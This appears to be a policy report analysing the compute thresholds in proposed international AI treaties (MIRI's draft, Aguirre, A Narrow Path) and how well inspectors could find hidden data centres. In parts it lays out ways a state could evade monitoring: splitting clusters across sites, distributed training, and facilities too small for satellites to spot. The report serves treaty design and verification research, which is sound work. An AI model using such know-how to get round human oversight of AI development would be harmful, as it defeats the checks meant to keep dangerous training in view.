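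Sources agree less on the threshold than this suggests. Belfield calls 10^26 FLOP an emerging standard, but the EU's figure is 10^25. The EU also counts compute used for synthetic data and for fine-tuning before release. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it always applies to only a few leading systems, whereas a threshold meant to limit dangerous capabilities would have to fall as training them takes less compute.

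### Why a filter makes a poor detection target

A domestic reporting threshold relies on the cooperation of the companies it covers. Regulators can identify these companies, which calculate their own compute, and the cloud providers that rent them chips can often confirm the result. A government that hides a data centre from inspectors will not report its compute, and it may own the chips itself, leaving no cloud provider to confirm the figure.

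This weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler consider them hard to circumvent because a developer who uses less compute to stay below the line will generally get a less capable and less risky model. But a state with a hidden cluster can evade the rule without training less, and is limited only by its chips. The EU AI Act also exempts military AI, as Aguirre points out, so it does not cover the programmes that a rival state would worry about most.

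Regulators can also correct a filter's mistakes. The provider of a harmless model above 10^25 FLOP can contest its classification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines confirm this right. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as powerful as the leading ones. An inspectorate searching for hidden chips can correct a false alarm by visiting the suspicious building and finding, for example, a cold store, but no later review will correct its failure to suspect a building that does contain chips.

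Measurement errors also matter more under a ban than in national regulation. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about the exact counting method because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, an error by a factor of two makes the leading models cross the threshold six months early or late, which a regulator can tolerate. Under a ban, the same error could determine whether one state accuses another of breaking a treaty.

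They also argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer needs, because it is too crude a measure of risk. A ban above a fixed number of operations goes well beyond using compute to decide safeguards. Al Ramiah and colleagues reasonably reply that tests of a model's capabilities cannot reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, so someone who fears such dangers may accept a crude ban. This reply supports a training limit, but it does not establish how small a violation inspectors would have to find.

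Suppose an agreement adopted the order's cluster figure, 10^20 FLOP/s, as its detection target for hidden facilities. By the rule of thumb Koopmanschap and Barten use, a cluster of that size would draw about 100 megawatts, ten times as much as the facilities they think satellites can reliably find. Inspectors could probably meet the target, but it would be almost worthless under the MIRI draft. Such a cluster would exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A cluster a hundredth as large, which inspectors would not be required to find, would exceed it in 29 days.

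The same target would make more sense with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which the larger cluster would need more than nine months to reach. Even then, a state could exploit the order's definition, which covers only machines in a single data centre, by splitting a cluster between two sites. An American company had little reason to do this just to avoid a report, but a state planning a prohibited training run might well do it.

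## Were the training limits derived from a threat?

MIRI and Aguirre chose their training limits by comparing them with existing models, not by estimating how much compute it takes to train a dangerous one. MIRI acknowledges that nobody can make that estimate yet and defends its limit as a precaution. Precaution is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^23 or 10^25.

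### Why MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP

MIRI would prefer to restrict what models can do, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A limit on compute can prevent a dangerous model from being trained. Ideally the limit would be as high as possible without substantially raising the risk of a catastrophe. MIRI writes that nobody knows how high that is, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train an artificial superintelligence (an AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) or an AI that could automate AI research.

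Scher and colleagues based the limit on existing models, setting it slightly below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI did not consider such models dangerous in the sense that matters for the agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect that models trained with 10^24 FLOP would not be dangerous either, given the algorithms of the time. This judgement about what seems safe does little to establish how much training compute would make a model dangerous.

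The same evidence would support a much higher limit. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and MIRI did not think that even the most advanced ones were dangerous yet. MIRI gives two main reasons for setting the limit well below those models, though neither determines how far below. The agreement would probably take a year or two to come into force, and by then better algorithms and data would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable. The leading models might also be close to dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

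MIRI accepts that its thresholds are bets. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute using algorithms from before the agreement. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is a bet that secret research after the agreement won't make even that amount enough.

The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, has a more practical origin. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They add that models trained with this much compute have so far appeared innocuous. Miotti shares their fear of superintelligence, but his 2023 treaty calls a tenth of that amount the "danger threshold", a name that suggests danger begins at a known point.

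Scher and colleagues explain why they want a limit on post-training, but not why it should be 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can download many of the models trained before the agreement, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could still prevent large modifications.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same three thresholds. Its commentary says that many of the draft's numbers are best guesses, should be treated "only as guesses", and would need further study before being finalised. The drafters included the numbers partly to make the text feel more concrete, and they do not claim that 10^24 FLOP is a scientific finding.

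### Aguirre's caps and the tiers of *A Narrow Path*

Aguirre says in a footnote that his cap of 10^27 FLOP is more compute than had been used to train any AI system by then, and that a larger or smaller number might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute. He puts the training compute of the leading models of early 2025 at between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so his cap would allow models trained with 10 to 100 times as much. MIRI's limit is 10 to 100 times lower than the training compute of those same models. The two proposals use the same measure, but their limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

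Aguirre's proposal and MIRI's draft also differ in how much they rely on a compute limit. Aguirre hopes that his caps will prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but he concedes that they might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He thinks a compute limit would have to be "quite low" to prevent an AI at the level of top human experts from disrupting society. He would deal with that danger mainly through strict liability for developers and safety rules based on what a system can do. MIRI's draft has only monitoring and restrictions on research to guard against dangerous models below its limit, so a lower limit matters more in that proposal.

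Aguirre's speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s can be compared with human speed using two estimates from his essay, though he doesn't present them as the basis for the cap. He estimates that an ordinary language model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, so at the cap it could work 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. People solve these puzzles in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would have needed roughly 10^20 FLOP/s to match them. The same cap could therefore limit one system to human speed while letting another run many thousands of times faster.

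Koopmanschap and Barten list the tiers in *A Narrow Path*, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, but give no reasons for them. The first tier starts at the bottom of Aguirre's range for leading models at the time, and the second is ten times the top of that range. The drafters may have based the tiers on existing models, but the match doesn't prove it. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path*, so its agreement with his figures is weak evidence that either number is right.

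PauseAI's limit is itself a comparison with an existing model, GPT-4.

| Proposal | Limit | Stated reason | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Slightly below models near the frontier, with a buffer for better algorithms | Existing models and precaution |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP for post-training | Prevents large modifications of existing models | Purpose only |
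| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Larger than any system trained by March 2025 | Existing models |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | Stops AI from operating too quickly | Purpose only; a starting value |
| PauseAI | More powerful than GPT-4 | Safety not guaranteed | Existing model |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Not in Koopmanschap and Barten's list | Unclear |

None of the reasons in the table is a comparison with the human brain or an estimate of the compute at which a particular danger appears.

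### What a derivation would need

To derive a training limit from a threat, drafters would have to name a harmful capability, estimate the least compute that could produce it, and set the limit below that estimate to allow for error. The IAEA's significant quantity has roughly this form, and critics who wanted lower values asked to cut them by a factor of only about eight.

Scher and colleagues do name a capability in their draft, which defines a superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No developer could safely test a model for that. Drafters could choose something easier to test, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to do AI research without human help, but they would have to choose carefully, because different capabilities need very different amounts of compute. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's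 system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, below every threshold in the proposals. AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can surpass human experts with very little compute, although it is not a weapon. A limit derived from the danger of specialised biological models could be far lower than one derived from superintelligence.

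For some aims, drafters would need little evidence beyond a comparison with existing models. MIRI gives the example of someone who worries about job losses and wants no model to be more capable than the best existing one. The harm this person fears begins at the frontier, so the frontier is the right starting point for a limit. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it wants to keep new models below the frontier only because it doesn't know how far above the frontier the unacceptable level of capability lies.

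The least compute that produces a dangerous capability is the hardest part to establish. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's error in predicting text falls as its training compute grows, and companies use them to forecast a large model's performance from small experiments. But a lower error does not by itself show whether a model can design a pathogen. MIRI explains that a forecaster would have to connect the error to something more meaningful, such as benchmark scores or the point at which people can no longer distinguish the model's text from a human's. The forecaster would then have to show that a high score corresponds to the same ability in the real world, which is notoriously difficult.

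Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. Both were improving quickly when MIRI set its limit, so a forecast based on one year's methods would overestimate the compute needed in the next. MIRI thinks researchers might be able to make solid predictions if the agreement stopped that progress. Governments would therefore have to adopt a limit before they could get the evidence to derive it properly. The draft would help produce some of this evidence, because inspectors could check whether models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP were becoming more capable.

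Experience with existing models cannot replace such a forecast. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP turns out to be harmless, that suggests other models trained with the same compute and methods are harmless too, but it doesn't show whether the danger begins at 10^25 or 10^29 FLOP. Testers may also wrongly judge a model harmless, because they often fail to draw out everything it can do.

#### Post-training and running the model

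A limit on training compute works best if most of a model's abilities come from its main training run. MIRI acknowledges many uncertainties about how compute spent later affects performance. Its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is 2% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually added half that share in 2024. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the same limit is 0.1% of training compute and would be much stricter. Deriving the right limit would require evidence of how much more dangerous a given amount of post-training makes models of different sizes, and the notes to the draft contain none.

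Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer while it runs. Aguirre reports that on a test of difficult science questions, where human experts average 70%, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56%, while its reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%. Longer reasoning explains only part of the difference, because OpenAI also trained the newer models to reason better. If Aguirre's estimate of o3's compute use is right, running it on between 100 and 1,000 ARC-AGI puzzles would use as much compute as MIRI would allow for training an entire model.

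Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP partly limits the use of trained models because it includes the compute for running them. The MIRI draft counts only training compute, although inspectors would monitor how people use chips in large clusters. Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness. They describe reasoning models as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs, and warn that the agreement might no longer be sufficient if governments wait too long. As of August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that using existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. If models became capable enough to do so, a limit on new training would leave those dangerous models in use.

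#### The size of the margin

The margin for error has to cover all of these uncertainties, and nobody can calculate it without estimating where the danger begins. If it began just above the largest models of early 2025, at 10^26 FLOP, MIRI's limit would leave a margin of a factor of about 100, while Aguirre's would allow training runs ten times larger than the dangerous one. If instead a developer with slightly better methods could reach the danger with the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, MIRI's margin would shrink to a factor of five. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI cites would use up that margin in about a year and a half. Both assumptions are arbitrary, but the available evidence doesn't rule out either one.

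### The argument from precaution

MIRI replies that governments should not wait for the missing evidence. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake rather than wait for someone to measure it.

The argument is that if the limit is too low, people lose the benefits of better models only until the authorities raise it, whereas if it is too high, someone may train a model that nobody can contain. Aguirre also appeals to precaution and adds that mistakes are hard to undo even before a model escapes control. Once a company has spent a great deal on a powerful system, it will be under pressure to deploy it, and others will try to steal or leak it. It is therefore risky to develop a system first and decide afterwards whether it is too dangerous.

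MIRI admits that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Its draft reduces the loss by letting people keep their existing models and by allowing exemptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of incredible growth. But Webb assumed that developers could keep building and fine-tuning models of that size. The MIRI draft would prohibit new ones and restrict fine-tuning, so his estimate supports Aguirre's cap better than MIRI's.

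Precaution is a convincing reason for a limit if one accepts that the danger is real and may be close, but it is much less useful for choosing the number. Taken alone, it would always favour a lower limit, until all training was banned. Drafters set limits above zero because they also care about the benefits of AI, hobbyists and what they can enforce, and they weigh these differently. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would be much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but it chose not to give much weight to this difference. Someone equally afraid of superintelligence who cared more about enforcement could reasonably choose a higher limit.

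Arms control treaties have used limits that did not separate safe weapons from dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. A 140-kiloton weapon can also destroy a city, but the limit made larger warheads harder to develop and gave both sides a fixed number instead of a phrase they could interpret differently. A training limit could do the same without marking the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

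The lack of an estimated danger point matters more for a detection target than for a legal limit. A legislator can choose a cautious limit and revise it later. Inspectors with a limited budget have to know which violations they must not miss, and they can't judge from a precautionary limit whether a secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is nearly harmless or nearly as bad as one of 10^26. With a limit derived from a threat, they could at least compare the size of a violation with the estimated danger point.

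The MIRI draft avoids this problem with a legal presumption. Anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create a superintelligence. Prosecutors and rival governments would not have to prove what the developer intended or what the model could do. But the rule treats even the smallest breach as an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity, even though the limit is a guess.

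## Where do the cluster-size figures come from?

Inspectors can't see from outside how many operations the chips in a building have performed, but they can count the chips. An agreement that limits training runs therefore also needs a limit on the number of chips that people may keep without monitoring. Scher and colleagues explain their figure by arguing that limiting how many operations per second unmonitored chips can perform makes an illegally large run "infeasibly slow".

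Their draft does this by defining a "covered chip cluster", which the owner must keep in a declared facility and open to inspectors. The definition contains three numbers, which correspond to three things that monitors could measure, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025): operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. The rule applies to any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s or has more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if they work together on the same job.

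H100s usually come in servers of eight, so two servers in one building stay within the limit and three exceed it. The rule applies to any chips that someone could set up to train or run AI, whatever the owner's purpose. According to the commentary on Article VII, some military and intelligence data centres will exceed 16 H100-equivalents without doing any AI work. These would still need monitoring, but inspectors could use less intrusive methods.

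### Why 16 chips?

The commentary on Article V gives several reasons for setting the figure at 16 chips. One is that the drafters wanted to spare hobbyists and consumers. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and keeping a few old games consoles would not put anyone over the limit. This is a good reason not to set the figure at one or two chips, but it doesn't favour 16 over 32, since even fewer hobbyists own 32.

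The drafters also wanted the figure to be low enough that any AI trained on unmonitored chips would pose little risk. They consider 16 chips "plausibly sufficient" for this, as long as governments also restrict AI research. Elsewhere MIRI concedes that a cluster of this size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The commentary says that the drafters settled on 16 partly because lower figures would be even less feasible. The difficulty of finding small sites therefore helped keep the number from falling further, but the drafters did not start from what inspectors can find.

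The commentary also mentions eight H100-equivalents as a figure that the agreement might need later. A footnote in the version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, apparently about the cluster size, says the limit is twice the "clearly-safe" one in the book. It adds only that the higher limit is probably still safe for some time. The head of the agreement's technical body could change the size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

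The commentary also describes an alternative that would tie the figure more closely to what monitors can manage. Governments would have ten days to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller ones. The limit would fall as intelligence services got better at searching, but states would have more opportunity to hide chips before the lower limits applied. The draft gives governments 120 days to declare and centralise every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

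### How long would 16 chips take?

The commentary's most specific argument for 16 chips is that the number "works well with" the draft's training thresholds. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. They would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the training limit of 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which makes their estimate of the chips' speed two and a half times as high.

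| Threshold in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s at 40%, 16-bit | 16 H100s at 50%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training limit | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP, training limit | 5 years | 2 years |

A drafter is safer using the faster column. The draft counts operations in whatever format the developer uses if that gives a higher total than converting them to 16-bit operations, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't increase a developer's legal allowance. But the measure of chip speed counts an H100 as one H100 in either format. Sixteen chips using 8-bit numbers therefore stay within the cluster limit, even though they approach the training limit twice as fast.

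The cluster-size limit makes a prohibited run slow but not impossible. MIRI writes that a run of 730 days would be unprecedentedly long "and might be detected", and the commentary calls it "somewhat impractical". Neither text explains why two years is long enough. Under the same assumptions, a minimum of five years would give a limit of six chips, and a minimum of one year would give a limit of 32. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may have to last for decades, so a patient violator would have time for a two-year run.

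The cluster size also depends on the training limit. Over two years of computing, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would correspond to about 16,000 chips, and a limit of 10^23 FLOP to fewer than two. Uncertainty about how much training compute is dangerous therefore makes the cluster figure uncertain too.

The cluster limit fits the other two thresholds much less well. Someone could legally keep 16 H100s at home and use them to break the post-training limit in about ten weeks, or to carry out a run that the draft requires them to declare in about a week. The commentary acknowledges that undeclared chips could reach this lower threshold. A smaller cluster limit would not solve the problem, because it would have to be less than a fifth of one chip to make a run of 10^22 FLOP take two years. Below the training limit, the draft has to rely on people declaring their runs honestly or on someone reporting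 them.

### Larger clusters in other proposals

The table below compares MIRI's cluster figure with those in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal. The last column shows how long a single cluster of each size would take to reach the training limit in the same proposal, assuming 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Cluster speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Rule above this size | Time to training limit |
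|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Declared site and monitoring | 5 years to 10^24 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 | About 100 | Licence | 790 years to 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | About 1,000 | Remote permission | 80 years to 10^27 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 | About 10,000 | Ban | 8 years to 10^27 FLOP |

MIRI has the strictest cluster figure, but it leaves the least time before an unmonitored cluster could break the training limit. MIRI's training limit is a thousandth of those in the other two proposals, while its cluster figure is only about a sixth of the licensing threshold in *A Narrow Path* and a sixtieth of Aguirre's figure. To get the same margin as Aguirre, MIRI would have to restrict people to a single H100. That restriction would conflict with its aim of sparing ordinary users and would be even harder for inspectors to enforce.

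The two tiers in *A Narrow Path* look as if the drafters chose them together. A cluster at the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the licensing threshold for training runs. A cluster at the prohibited size would take just as long to reach the prohibited 10^27 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten's list, the source of these figures, doesn't explain the match, which could be a coincidence of round numbers. According to its announcement, *A Narrow Path* is meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years. In that time, one cluster just below the licensing threshold would perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a fortieth of the training limit, so it could not break the ban on its own.

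The table leaves out Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s because it applies to a model in use. For a model in steady use, Aguirre approximates this rate by the total speed of the cluster running it. The cap would therefore stop a company from devoting much more than 100,000 H100s to one model at full speed. But the company could own a larger data centre and run several models in it, so inspectors can't use the cap to decide what size of site to look for.

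### Why 25 gigabits per second?

A limit on cluster size needs a rule for which chips count as one cluster. The MIRI draft counts all chips in the same place together and uses the 25 Gbit/s test for chips in different places. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters wanted a speed below that of the connections between AI machines but above almost any internet connection outside data centres. Two neighbours who each own a powerful computer would therefore not form a cluster just by being online.

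The test relies on the assumption that chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data. Developers have usually considered consumer internet connections far too slow for this. The commentary on Article VII uses the same assumption to suggest a way of restricting data centres. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model, so inspectors could fit a data centre with slow cables to make sure that its chips only run existing models.

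Any figure between the speed of ordinary internet connections and that of AI interconnects would serve this purpose. The 2023 US executive order used 100 Gbit/s in its definition of a cluster, four times MIRI's 25 Gbit/s. MIRI gives reasons for choosing a figure in this range, but not for choosing 25 over 20 or 50.

The draft doesn't legally need the connection-speed figure, because chips that work together on the same job count as a cluster however slow their connection is. But to apply that rule, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. Connection speed is easier to establish, and the owner can't get around it by misdescribing the workload.

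### Training across many sites

A cluster limit applies to a single site, so it helps enforce a limit on a whole training run only if large runs need large sites. Distributed training reduces that need by spreading a run over several sites. If a violator can make many small sites work together, each can stay within the cluster limit while their combined compute exceeds the training limit. The problem is the same whether the cluster limit is 16, 100 or 1,000 chips.

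Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that advances in these methods could make it harder for governments to detect training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that developers train leading models in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". It also quotes a source that doubts whether training over slow connections can keep up with the frontier. The strongest sceptic it cites, Mueller, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing. That claim is too strong for the largest models, which still need many specialised chips from a few manufacturers. But it is a fair reason to doubt that limiting the size of each site would control total compute.

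The original MIRI draft already prohibited this kind of training, because it counted chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. It also restricted research into distributed methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. MIRI admitted in an April 2026 post that a prohibition isn't necessarily enforceable. Inspectors who found a single small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to anything larger.

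MIRI responded by adding the memory test. Its earlier definition measured only speed, and the commentary still describes speed as more important than memory. But chips differ in how much memory they have for their speed, so some sites could stay under the speed limit and still handle larger models than 16 H100s can. The 1,280 GB figure is the memory of 16 H100s with 80 GB each, so the memory test doesn't change how many H100s people can keep unmonitored. If another chip were equally fast but had twice the memory, people could keep only eight of them unmonitored.

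According to the April post, the new test "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across unregistered sites and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. The post summarised a then-unpublished MIRI report, which appeared on 28 May 2026 as Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Rahman also finds that the violator would need about five times as many sites, but puts the cost increase at roughly 50%. The two cost figures may describe different cases, because the report's is for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and the post doesn't specify a size. Both come from MIRI's own simulation, which extrapolates from smaller experiments.

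The number of sites probably matters more than the cost, since a government willing to break a treaty may also be willing to pay 50% more, or even twice as much. More sites mean more purchases, more staff and more places for an inspector or informant to notice something. If each site had an independent 1% chance of discovery, inspectors would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of ten sites and about a 40% chance of finding at least one of fifty. The 1% figure is invented, and neither the post nor the report estimates the real one.

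Article II of the draft now includes the memory test, but Article V still describes unmonitored chips as those with a capacity below 16 H100-equivalents, and the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has no memory test. Once a treaty is in force, a state could use such a discrepancy to argue that a site with too much memory was legal.

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett (2026), one of the drafters, thinks that a memory limit for unmonitored clusters "might be sufficient" if distributed training improves. If that limit isn't enough, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but Barnett warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. A limit of eight chips would allow only a single standard server, and MIRI already doubts that inspectors could reliably find two servers.

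## How small a hidden facility can monitoring find?

Koopmanschap and Barten, who try to answer this question most directly, conclude that monitors can find most facilities with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, facilities quickly become much harder to find. They think monitors can't rule out a deliberately hidden facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

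The researchers asked whether each measure in the eight works they reviewed would remain effective as the compute needed for a violation shrank. They call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For hidden facilities, they compared sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents and looked for features that would set each apart from ordinary buildings. They used equipment makers' data sheets, American building statistics and other researchers' estimates, and did not search for any facilities themselves.

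### What a site looks like as it shrinks

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the owner has to remove. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 MW and is normally found at very large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, so an analyst looking at a satellite image might notice that it has far more cooling equipment than is normal for a building its size.

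The contrast is less helpful than it looks. The US government survey behind the percentages counted about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, almost all of them in the group of smaller buildings, so 3% still means well over 100,000 with cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a 10 MW site would need tall arrays on the ground, while some commercial buildings have only small units on the roof. That difference would rule out some buildings, but they don't estimate how many.

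Manufacturers' designs for facilities of 1,000 H100-equivalents use air-cooled chillers instead of the cooling towers found at larger sites. These chillers are long boxes that also stand on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container, with nothing on the outside to distinguish it. Its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

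Better pictures would not solve this problem. Drones and aircraft can capture details a few centimetres across, but they too show only a building's exterior, and a state can close its airspace to them, but not to satellites. Infrared images might help, since chips run day and night. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, and Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten group infrared with ordinary satellite images and base their size estimates on visible equipment, so they do not establish whether infrared could lower the limit below 10 MW.

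Electricity records have a similar weakness, because data centres are not the only customers that draw a large, steady load around the clock. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. A utility would notice a customer drawing 10 MW but could not tell from the load alone whether the customer was training AI. A 100 kW load could belong to any of a very large number of businesses with refrigeration or telecoms equipment. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, whose government may refuse to share them.

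Legitimate data centres make hidden AI facilities harder to find. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish data centres that run AI from those that don't, so any ordinary data centre could be secretly running it. Koopmanschap and Barten take their data centre counts from *Compute at Scale* (2023), in which Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The count above 10 MW is probably too low, because it misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves.

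Pilz and Heim do not give the number of sites above 1 MW, the power of a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that it is between roughly 1,325 and 30,000. The lower end should be 335, because there must be at least as many sites above 1 MW as above 10 MW, and there may be as few as 335 above 10 MW.

The table shows these counts and how long each cluster would take to reach the lowest and highest limits in the general training bans, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

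| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | No estimate | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335–1,325 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 335–30,000 | 29 days | 80 years |
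| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 | 10 months | 800 years |

The counts help explain why inspectors can't visit every suspected site. If they could visit 500 data centres a year, they would need one to three years to visit all those above 10 MW and 20 to 60 years to visit all those above 0.1 MW. These estimates assume that inspectors have a list of data centres, which would not include a hidden facility.

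### The evidence for 10 megawatts

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all those below. There were only four of these, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many were above 10 MW.

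Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that recognised half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The largest site it missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample contained none between that and 10 MW, so we don't know whether the classifier would work well at 5 MW. The 10 MW figure is a round number above the largest missed site, not a measured detection limit.

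The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret without the number of sites. If there were ten, a classifier with a true success rate of 75% would have about a 6% chance of identifying them all. Clymer would have needed at least 29 sites without a miss to rule out a rate below 90% with the usual 95% confidence. The IAEA uses a 90% detection probability for a high level of assurance, so a treaty body might well want that much evidence.

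Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. This matters a great deal in a search because very few of a country's buildings are data centres. If the classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false alarms, and inspectors would have to check them all to find perhaps one hidden cluster. The sample also came from known data centres, and a facility that a government has kept secret may look different.

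Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on one piece of open research, which can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but not that smaller sites are undetectable. Their analysis of cooling equipment, which doesn't depend on the classifier, gives a separate reason to expect detection to get harder somewhere between 10 MW and 1 MW. The general trend is therefore better supported than the exact figure, and a treaty drafter who set 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size that satellites can reliably find would be relying on the weaker part of the evidence.

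### How Epoch AI finds data centres

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has searched for real sites on a much larger scale. Its researchers start from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases, then confirm the details with satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

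In autumn 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier figure of 15%. So a research institute using public documents and commercial satellite images can locate a large part of the world's AI compute, and its coverage has grown quickly.

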